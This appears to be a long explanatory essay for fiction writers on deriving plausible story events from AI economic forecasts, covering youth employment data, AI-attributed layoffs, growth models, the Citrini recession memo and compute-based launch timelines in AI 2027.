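The invented company uses AI for half of what it can do, which is far above anything in the current data. Korinek and colleagues draw on US Census Bureau surveys of businesses from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, and because large firms use it more, those firms had 32% of all employees. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. None of these figures is a good substitute for the diffusion share, since a firm counts as a user even if it has AI write one newsletter a month. The researchers therefore set diffusion at 10%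 for mid-2026. They estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks then, so it was involved in about 1.4% of all work.

At that level, even a correct model would predict effects too small to see in national figures. The three scenarios also start from the same values in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before 2028, so present data can't show which is right. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and adoption grow, though the article adds that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

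AI may already be affecting young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

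Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the 19% gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and hardly from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The figure is therefore not the share of young workers who have lost their jobs. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations, and no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper.

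Critics doubt that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reported in June that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. They have more trouble ruling out education, because the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of schooling. This could mean that graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is replacing exactly what graduates learned. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

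Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic and one of the scenarios' co-authors, sees no significant effect on the US labour market yet. According to Fortune (2026), he found that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. Older workers outnumber young workers in most occupations, and a graduate who never gets a first job in software may take one in a restaurant and so not count as unemployed.

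The clearest pattern in the payroll data is a difference between age groups, which the Anthropic Institute's model could not have produced because it does not distinguish workers by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have so far adjusted employment rather than base salaries, which have changed little. This hints that the version of the model with slow-moving wages fits better than the one where pay collapses.

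### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

A writer who wants a layoff in a story will probably turn to the monthly reports of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by stated reason. Its total for November 2026 was 75,321, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report. They attributed 25,107 to economic conditions.

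From January to November this year, employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts. *Here's why it's so hard to find a job* (ConsumerAffairs, 2025) reported 54,694 for the same months of 2025, so the number has grown 2.6-fold. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, mainly because the government had cut so many jobs in 2025. Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, so the cuts blamed on AI amount to fewer than one job in a thousand.

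The monthly figures are erratic. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026). Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) puts the total for the first half of the year at 101,743. Subtracting that and the November figure from the total for the year leaves fewer than 20,000 for July through October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the series evidently depends on which large companies restructure in a given month and how they explain it. A writer therefore can't infer the share of tasks automated from it.

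There are also good reasons to doubt the explanations companies give for layoffs. Outlook Business quotes Daniel Zhao, who points out that a company can name AI as the reason for a layoff when it isn't the real one, and Fabian Stephany, who suspects that firms use AI "to make good excuses". In November, Semafor's *US layoffs surge in October* (2025) described analysts' complaints about "AI-washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts caused by bad management or ordinary cost-cutting. It also cited *The Economist*'s explanation that firms which hired too many people after the pandemic are returning to normal.

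Investors may reward a company for mentioning AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs, accounting for 26% of* (2026) gives the example of Allbirds, a maker of trainers whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. The same article reports Andy Challenger's view that the money for the eliminated jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is doing the work. A firm that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres can honestly attribute the layoffs to AI even if AI can't do any of their tasks.

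But the Challenger figures also miss companies that stop hiring graduates, because companies don't announce this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that most of the change comes from such reduced hiring. The figures could therefore exaggerate AI's part in layoffs and still understate its effect on employment.

The November report shows that an announced job cut may lead to few layoffs. That month, Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Across the economy, 11% of workers ordinarily leave their jobs each year, and at that rate nearly 30% of a workforce leaves within three years. The company might therefore reach its target largely by not replacing people, although the headlines that December were about layoffs. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger noted that consumer-goods makers and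 insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and were tying it to long-term plans.

### Job events that a task share can support

A writer can use a task share and an adoption figure to work out how people spend their working day. If AI does 12% of all work and about 20% of office work, a scene in an ordinary office where nobody uses it would look odd. Showing people using AI at work is a modest event, but it needs the fewest extra assumptions.

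A slowdown in hiring is the next easiest to justify. It fits the arithmetic, since employers can leave posts empty before they dismiss anyone, and what Brynjolfsson and colleagues see in the payroll records. Posts that are never advertised are hard to dramatise, so the writer can show a 23-year-old sending off her hundredth application instead. The writer still needs to assume that demand for the product doesn't grow enough to use up the labour saved.

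To include a layoff, the writer has to add a further fact to the story. The need for labour might be falling faster than people leave, which for office workers means by more than about 0.6% a month. AI might be able to do nearly everything in one department and very little in the rest of the firm, or the company might already be in trouble. In the invented story where the insurance company closes its claims department, the writer has to assume that AI can handle nearly all of the claims and that the directors would rather close the department in May than let it shrink.

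An announcement that blames AI for job cuts is plausible at almost any share of tasks automated. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record, a few months after AI was involved in an estimated 1.4% of the economy's work. A writer can put such an announcement in nearly any year without contradicting a model, so readers can learn very little from it about how far AI has come.

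A rise in national unemployment needs the most support from the rest of the story. In the substantial scenario, unemployment reaches 4.6%, half a point above the actual October 2026 rate of 4.1%. An ordinary slowdown could easily cause such a rise, so characters should disagree about whether AI is responsible. For unemployment among office workers to reach 18%, AI has to do 30% of all work by 2030, mostly without human help. There also have to be few new tasks for people, who struggle to change occupation and whose pay falls too slowly to keep them employed. A writer who wants that crisis should show at least some of these conditions developing in earlier chapters.

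## What events follow from a given rate of world economic growth?

A growth rate covers the whole economy, so it is even harder to turn into a scene than a share of tasks. The writer also has to choose a growth rate that fits the AI in the story, which is difficult because forecasters who have similar AI in mind expect growth rates that differ by a factor of five or more.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives results for the world economy from Epoch AI's GATE model. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' forecasts for the United States.

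| What AI can do | Economy | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of tasks (GATE, default settings) | World | More than 20% |
| 40% of tasks (GATE, with three added brakes) | World | 12% |
| 50–70% of tasks (GATE, default settings) | World | About 30% |
| Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people (Karger and colleagues) | United States | About 4% |

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how AI's abilities turn into economic output. Comparing a country with the world explains little of it, since the world economy normally grows only about one percentage point faster than the American economy.

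The range can be almost as wide within a single model. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, compares a world that has only AI tools with one where AI agents match or outdo people at their tasks and can copy themselves. Over 20 simulated years, the agents add a mean of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth and a median of 2.6. In runs where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the difference in annual growth reaches 25 points or more by 2045.

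### Why growth is so fast in GATE

In GATE, AI speeds up growth mainly by adding workers. A country can't double its human workforce in a year, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. More chips, better chips and better algorithms all enlarge the combined workforce.

Sceptics usually reply that the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else, which economists call a Baumol effect. GATE represents the strength of this effect with a number, ρ, which is −0.65 by default. The further ρ is below zero, the less extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of another.

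A simplified calculation shows how much growth this allows. Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of a share *f* of tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. The economy's total labour input, with human and AI work combined, then rises by a factor of

(1 − *f*)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) ≈ 1/(1 − *f*)^2.54

When *f* is 40%, the factor is about 3.7. If people can't move to other tasks, the exponent drops to 1.54 and the factor to 2.2. Both factors are upper bounds, because chips limit the amount of AI labour, and output also depends on buildings and machines.

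The formula doesn't include time, so a writer can't get a growth rate from the share of tasks AI does without also knowing how long AI took to reach that share. A 3.7-fold increase in labour is growth of about 14% a year if AI takes ten years to reach 40% of tasks, but about 3% a year if it takes forty.

Epoch AI's researchers thought GATE's default results were too aggressive, so they added three optional assumptions that slow growth. The first is that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks. The third prevents people from moving between tasks. With all three switched on, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which Potlogea and Ho compare to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Growth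 still passes 30% a year around when AI can do every task.

The brakes do less to correct the model's unrealistically high investment in AI. In Potlogea and Ho's default run, investment starts at 24% of world output. The first brake barely changes this, and the first two together reduce it to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho argue that spending this much could be worthwhile, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI that could do everything would capture much of that. They admit they don't really know why actual investment is so much lower.

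In GATE's default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chances of this at around one in a thousand in Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell points out that the average includes people who mine ore by hand in sub-Saharan Africa. Fradkin mentions housing, where politics limits construction, and medicine, where new treatments need clinical trials. If half of the economy grows by 3%, the other half has to grow by 43% for the average to reach 23%.

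Benzell and Fradkin also see little justification for the S-shaped curve that GATE assumes between effective compute and automation. They object, too, that GATE uses the same substitution parameter, ρ, for every pair of tasks, so hedge trimming can replace bus driving as easily as any other task can. They acknowledge that economists often make this simplification, but think it matters more in GATE.

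Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. They say that GATE is meant for qualitative lessons, and that continuing to add factors that slow growth would start to force it towards a chosen answer. They also note that some AI researchers find GATE too conservative because it leaves out the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software without more chips. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is about right. A writer can reasonably use GATE's idea that growth may take off well before AI can do everything, but not its dates.

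### What the forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 academic economists, 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. These counts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

The survey described three possible levels of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, and writes books good enough to have won a Pulitzer Prize in 2025. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The scenario also requires AI to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average.

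The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow by about 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2% in typical official and private forecasts. If the rapid scenario came true, experts expected about 4%, and the economists alone expected 3.5%. Growing at 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little extra growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains. No developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. Some added that AI might reduce GDP if it pushed many people out of work altogether. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

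Respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. The 4% therefore includes their guesses about delay, so a writer shouldn't use it for a world where every firm already relies on such AI. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

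Karger and colleagues then found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Two writers can therefore agree completely about the technology and still set their stories in very different economies.

### Doubling times and power stations

A doubling time makes a growth rate easier to picture. For growth *g* a year, it is

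ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Electricity gives a rough idea of the construction involved. The table assumes that a power station starts up five years after the decision to build it. If electricity demand grows as fast as the economy, the capacity under construction has to equal (1 + *g*)⁵ − 1 times existing capacity. The last column assumes that demand grows only half as fast. Neither column includes replacements for old power stations.

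| Growth | Source of the figure | Output doubles in | Capacity under construction | If demand grows half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | US, survey's rapid scenario | 18 years | 22% | 10% |
| 12% | World, GATE with brakes | 6 years | 76% | 34% |
| 15% | US, the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario | 5 years | 101% | 44% |
| 23% | World, GATE default for 2027 | 3.3 years | 182% | 72% |

At 4% growth, a story set in the United States can look fairly familiar. Builders are busy, and some towns argue about a new gas plant. The country's last decade of growth above 3.5% was 1992 to 2001, and people who lived through it did not find the world unrecognisable.

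World growth of 12% would be much stranger than the East Asian comparison suggests. The fast-growing Asian economies could import machinery and sell their products to richer countries, but the world as a whole has nobody to import from. Suppliers everywhere would run short of transformers, cement and electricians at the same time, so a story should include bidding wars and delays even if AI works perfectly.

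If the United States kept growing at 15% a year, it would have to double its power system every five years. If the world grew at 23% and a power station took five years to build, the capacity under construction at any time would equal 182% of the capacity already running. If a station took only one year, that figure would fall to 23%. These projects need to appear early in the story, because a boom in 2032 depends on decisions made in 2027, unless the writer has robots build much faster.

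The writer also has to decide how long the growth lasts. The 15% figure is for one year, which leaves the economy a long way from doubling. A year of fast growth can also be a recovery. Benzell jokes that the easiest way to get 23% growth in 2027 would be to destroy a lot of the economy in 2026. Losing about 19% of output in 2026 and regaining it in 2027 would be enough.

### AI output that GDP doesn't show

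AI can also become much more productive while official GDP hardly changes. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which buys electricity and labour from the rest of the country. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus the cost of what it buys. For 2025, in billions of dollars, this comes to roughly

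110 (computing for research and training) + 164 (AI services) − 12 (electricity) − 11 (labour) = 251

That is about as much as the annual revenue of US passenger airlines. The island's nominal output grew by about 145% in 2025. But AI also became far cheaper for the same performance, and after adjusting for this, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the island's real output grew by about 2,600%, or 27-fold.

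GDP misses most of this increase for several reasons. Businesses buy much of AI's output to make other things, but GDP counts only final products. Statisticians split AI across many industries, and they rarely assume that a product's quality-adjusted price falls by more than 20–30% a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output falls by 94%. Free chatbots earn no revenue from their users for GDP to count. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) adds that statisticians have trouble tracking cross-border inputs and changes in how firms work.

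The 27-fold increase is easy to over-interpret. At 2023 prices, the island's output in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The adjustment also relies on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey say the connection between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They had to assume that companies divide their computing power equally between serving customers and research, because there is little data on the split.

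Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement had passed straight into final products, it would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that official figures are badly wrong today. Earlier studies reached a similar conclusion about the internet. They think AI could eventually be different, because computers and websites still needed people to use them, while AI may replace those people.

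So a writer can plausibly show a government economist reporting 2.5% growth in the same month that a laboratory celebrates a huge advance. But if the story's economy really grows by 12% and the official figure is 2.5%, the statisticians are missing 9.5 points, more than twice the upper bound for 2025. That would be believable only if AI were a much larger part of the economy.

### Citrini's recession

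*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the investment research firm Citrini Research in February 2026, is a story that depends heavily on how GDP works. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, and its preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the story, AI agents replace American office workers, who then spend less. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to save money, and dismiss more people. By mid-2027, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. A year later, unemployment is 10.2%, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. The largest cloud companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres.

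Pundits in the story talk about "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this idea in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). He explains that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody, so if workers receive less, owners receive more. The owners spend some of it and save the rest, which funds investment. He argues that Citrini's story requires consumer spending to collapse while investment booms, and that Citrini never reconciles the two.

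One of Citrini's own examples supports him. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million as profit if its sales don't fall. No income has disappeared, so total spending falls only if the people who now receive the money spend less of it than the workers did.

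They might well spend less. Suppose, as an invented example, that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 50. If 10% of GDP moves from workers to owners, consumer spending falls by 4% of GDP. Total spending must still satisfy

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

so something else has to rise by 4% of GDP to prevent a recession. Citrini's data centres cost $600–800 billion a year, or 2–3% of a $28 trillion economy, and only the increase since the layoffs began can help to fill the gap. On these numbers, a data-centre boom and a recession can happen together.

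Albrecht is therefore right about Ghost GDP, but the accounting doesn't rule out the crash. Income equalled output in the Great Depression too, even as both fell. His better argument is that price changes usually limit a downturn. When AI makes services cheaper, customers can buy more of them or spend the savings on other things. In Citrini's own scenario, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, which would normally encourage people to borrow and build. Citrini answers that lower rates can ease the financial crisis but not the job losses, because AI still does office work far more cheaply than people do. That explains why the old jobs don't come back, but not why cheaper loans wouldn't raise spending elsewhere in the economy.

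Albrecht accepts that economies sometimes spiral downwards, but says that Citrini never gives a specific reason why the forces that normally stop a spiral would fail. The story does give one, a financial crisis in which software companies default on their loans, life insurers turn out to hold much of that debt, and unemployed professionals begin to miss mortgage payments. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks a financial crisis caused by failing businesses is vaguely plausible but unlikely. He complains that Citrini uses no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't see what it assumes.

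The memo is also inconsistent about how much the economy produces. Unemployment of 10.2% means employment has fallen by roughly 6%. If output has fallen by 2%, each remaining worker produces about 4% more, so rising productivity is compatible with a recession. But the memo says that in 2028 "the output is still there", even though it has reported a fall in real GDP and never mentions a recovery.

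GATE could not have produced this recession or ruled it out. Its single household receives both wages and profits, so shifting income between them doesn't change spending. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* includes a scenario inspired by Citrini, "AI eats all the jobs", which the firm says it rebuilt on more coherent economics. To fix Citrini's version, a writer would have to show who receives the income that workers lose, and why nobody borrows and spends enough of it when interest rates fall.

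## What does growth in effective compute imply for training runs and product launches?

Effective compute looks like the easiest model output to turn into events, because AI companies seem to have followed the same routine for years. A company gets more computing power and better algorithms, uses them in a larger training run to produce a more capable model, and launches that model as a product. If every step were reliable, a writer could work out when products launch directly from a curve of effective compute.

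### From effective compute to a training run

A tenfold rise in effective compute can mean a training run ten times as large, or a run of the same size with algorithms ten times as efficient. The larger run requires someone to build data centres, but outsiders may not notice the gain in efficiency.

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power and algorithms each improve about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. On these trends, effective compute, which combines the two, grows tenfold a year, but the number of operations in the largest training run grows only 3.2-fold. A writer who applies the tenfold rate to operations will overstate the size of the company's largest training run by a factor of 100 after four years.

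AI 2027 avoids this problem by counting raw operations. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2×10^25 operations, and Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025, at 10^27. Dean's forecast allows a reader to reconstruct such figures. While OpenBrain trains Agent-1, the world has AI chips equivalent to 18 million H100s. The company uses 9% of them, and devotes 40% of its share to training:

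18,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100s

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and Dean assumes that companies achieve around 30% of this in practice. At that rate, 650,000 H100s perform about 4×10^27 operations in eight months, which is his figure for Agent-1.

The company's share of the world's chips, the fraction it uses for training and the length of the run are all linking assumptions. If OpenBrain used 20% of its chips for training instead of 40%, it would have half the compute for its training run with the same data centres. This fraction is hard to know from outside the company. In a March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu drew on the stock-market listings of two AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs take up only a minority of companies' spending on computing for research and development.

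### "A thousand times more than GPT-4"

In AI 2027's passage on late 2025, OpenBrain is building data centres that will be able to train a model with 10^28 operations, "a thousand times more than GPT-4". With GPT-4 at 2×10^25 operations, the ratio is actually 500.

A footnote to the sentence gives the length of the run, 150 days, and refers readers to Dean's forecast, but doesn't explain the factor of a thousand. Another footnote puts OpenBrain's network of data centres at 2.5 million H100s. At 30% of their top speed, these would perform 9.7×10^27 operations in 150 days, so 10^28 is consistent with a network of that size.

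The factor of a thousand fits a different run, the training of Agent-2, which OpenBrain carries out from April 2026 to March 2027. Dean puts this run at 2×10^28 operations, and in a note he divides that by GPT-4's 2×10^25. AI 2027's *Research*, the page that introduces the background forecasts, also predicts models with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2027. The sentence in the story probably combines the size of one run with the ratio for another. A more charitable reading is possible because OpenBrain plans to at least double its network during 2026, and the doubled network could perform 2×10^28 operations in 150 days, but neither footnote gives this reading.

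A factor of two matters more in a story told month by month than on a chart that spans five orders of magnitude, where it hardly shows. Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, so a factor of two is about seven months of growth.

The graphic beside the text lists Agent-1 at 4×10^27 operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. But the passage introduces Agent-1 soon after the sentence about 10^28 operations, which can also mislead readers into assuming that Agent-1 is the model the new data centres will train.

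### Schoolchildren and remote workers

More compute has usually produced better models, but readers can't tell from a number of operations what a model can do, so Aschenbrenner compares models with people. He likens GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expects another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and concludes that AI will make a second jump of the same size. That would take it from the level of a smart high-schooler to that of an expert with a PhD, and probably to what he calls a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could take on like a new employee.

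Some of what he says about 2027 is simple arithmetic. If training GPT-4 took three months, or about 130,000 minutes, then 100,000 times as much effective compute would do it in little more than a minute. But the labels "high-schooler" and "remote worker" don't follow from that arithmetic. They are linking assumptions that depend on several claims the compute figures can't support.

One assumption is that GPT-4 resembles a high-schooler. Aschenbrenner argues that it beats most high-schoolers at exams and can do things that would be impressive in someone of that age. He also calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed", and notes that GPT-4 is much better than a high-schooler at some tasks and can't do others at all. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the comparison the first "leap of faith" in his essay, because it is the baseline for the rest of the argument.

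The labels also rest on the assumption that equal increases in effective compute move a model equally far through the stages of education. There is good evidence that more compute improves models in some way. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models went from about 5% right in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024, much faster than professional forecasters had expected. But the idea of what comes after high school is based on the metaphor, not the MATH scores, because high-schoolers go on to university and then get jobs. Aschenbrenner even jokes that AI is a child growing up at three times the normal speed, who has just graduated and will soon be taking the reader's job. A writer who compared GPT-4 to an encyclopaedia that answers questions would have the same curve but no reason to expect the model to graduate and get a job.

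To get to the remote worker, Aschenbrenner also assumes progress in "unhobbling," his word for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or teaching it to work through a problem step by step. His remote worker has to absorb a company's internal documents and conversations as a new employee would, work on one project for weeks, and use a computer the way a person does. His chart of effective compute doesn't include these changes. If unhobbling falls short, he writes, the result could be expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. A story could therefore show either outcome after the same five orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

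He thought the chain could also break if companies ran out of text to train on. When he wrote, Meta had already trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). He estimated that a large public copy of the internet contained about 30 trillion, not counting duplicates. Repeating text helps for a while, but the benefit nearly disappears after about 16 repetitions. He expected companies to find a way around this, but acknowledged "a very real chance things stall out".

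AI 2027 more usefully describes Agent-1 as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-defined coding problems very quickly, but is bad at video games it hasn't played before. The description is still a linking assumption, but it gives a writer both failures and successes to put into scenes, and it doesn't imply that models improve the way people do as they get older.

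### Better models without bigger runs

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an online review of the story's first six months, reports that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5. The comparison relies on an Epoch AI estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published the figures. A writer who planned a story around compute alone would almost certainly have made GPT-5 the larger run. Companies choose model numbers for marketing, so writers can't infer training compute from them.

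A smaller run can lead to a better product because much of the improvement comes after a company has built the base model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the company teaches it to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks, often by rewarding successful attempts.

Aschenbrenner gives several examples of how much post-training, tools and supporting software can add. METR, which tests AI systems, tried different versions of GPT-4 on tasks that require a model to act independently. The base model succeeded at 5% of them, the version OpenAI first released at 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and supporting software at nearly 40%. On a set of real software-engineering problems, GPT-4 by itself solved about 2%, while Devin, a coding agent, solved between 14% and 23%. An Epoch AI survey found that such techniques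 are often equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. A writer who tracks only the size of training runs will miss these gains.

Dean's forecast already takes much of this into account. He expects OpenBrain to use an average of 4 million H100s in 2026, with 40% of them on training and 40% of that on pre-training. For the end of 2027, he expects 15 million H100s, with 20% on training and only 5% of that on pre-training. Multiplying these out gives

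2026: 4,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 640,000 H100s

late 2027: 15,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 150,000 H100s

OpenBrain's total computing power nearly quadruples while its pre-training shrinks by about three quarters. Dean writes that there are no large pre-training runs in 2027, because the company keeps improving the large model it trained in 2026. He also expects its most intelligent model to shrink from about 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to 2 trillion by the end of 2027. A scene in which engineers create Agent-4 by starting an enormous run from scratch would therefore contradict the forecast behind the story, though most readers probably imagine it that way.

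Companies also sell several versions of one model. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini months after Agent-1, and in July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months, but they leave the smaller releases out of the story for brevity.

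### The decision to launch

The table compares Dean's training runs with what OpenBrain does with each model in AI 2027.

| Model | Training period | Operations | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10^27 | Already public in late 2025 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 4×10^27 | Released in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 2×10^28 | Withheld, then stolen |
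| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 10^28 more | Withheld, but a smaller version comes out in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 10^28 more | Secret until a leak in October 2027 |

The largest single run in the table produces Agent-2, which OpenBrain does not launch at the time. OpenBrain claims to be withholding the model because it is dangerous, but mainly wants to use it for its own research. It releases models publicly in response to competitors, launching Agent-1 after several rivals match Agent-0, and Agent-3-mini after rivals approach the level OpenBrain's own coding AI had reached in January.

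AI 2027 calls "finishes training" "a bit of a misnomer" because OpenBrain keeps training its models on new data and replacing them with updated versions. Since it isn't clear when a model is ready, a writer can't set a launch date just by adding a few months of testing to the end of a run.

Dean expects commercial reasons to delay releases in 2027 too, because the best models will be worth more to the company doing research than as products. The share of its computing power that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, but the amount still grows more than twentyfold, to about 2 million H100s.

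GPT-2 is a real example of how much can happen between finishing a model and launching it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. A novelist giving GPT-2 a launch date would have to decide which version counts.

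According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It then tested the model and worked on its safety before announcing it about seven months later, in March 2023. A writer could not have worked out the length of that delay from even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's computing power.

An unreleased model can still produce public events. *Checking in on AI-2027* describes how OpenAI entered an experimental model in the ICPC, a university programming contest, in 2025. The model solved all twelve problems and outperformed every human team. The review said OpenAI might release it within days, but called this speculation, and noted that the model might have needed fewer operations than Agent-0. The contest result was good evidence that OpenAI had a better model than those it offered publicly, but revealed little about the model's size or when anyone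 could buy it.

### Launches that compute can support

Compute figures are most useful for estimating the scale and cost of a training run. Dean estimates that in 2025, owning and running the equivalent of one H100 for its working life of roughly four years costs about $25,000. The 650,000 that train Agent-1 cost about $16 billion, and the run uses them for eight months, a sixth of their working life, so it costs about $2.7 billion. The company's budget gives a similar figure. Dean expects it to spend $12.5 billion on computing in 2025, and 40% of eight months' spending is $3.3 billion. GPT-4 cost around $100 million, so Agent-1 uses 200 times as many operations for about 30 times the money. At 750 watts for each H100, the run also needs nearly half a gigawatt.

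A writer can turn these figures into story events such as a loan, a power contract or an argument over the budget, and can also use them to rule events out. With the chips that Dean assigns to Agent-1, a run of 10^28 operations would take about twenty months, so OpenBrain couldn't start one in July 2025 and finish before early 2027 unless it used more of its chips for training. The writer can work out the earliest date for a model of a given size from compute, but not the latest, because the company might wait a year or never release it.

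Writers can also use trends in compute to estimate how many large models will exist at a given date. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If a story set in 2030 had only three models of that size, the writer would need to explain why there were so few. Epoch AI counts only notable models that companies have announced and whose compute it can estimate, so its count wouldn't include a secret model like Agent-2.

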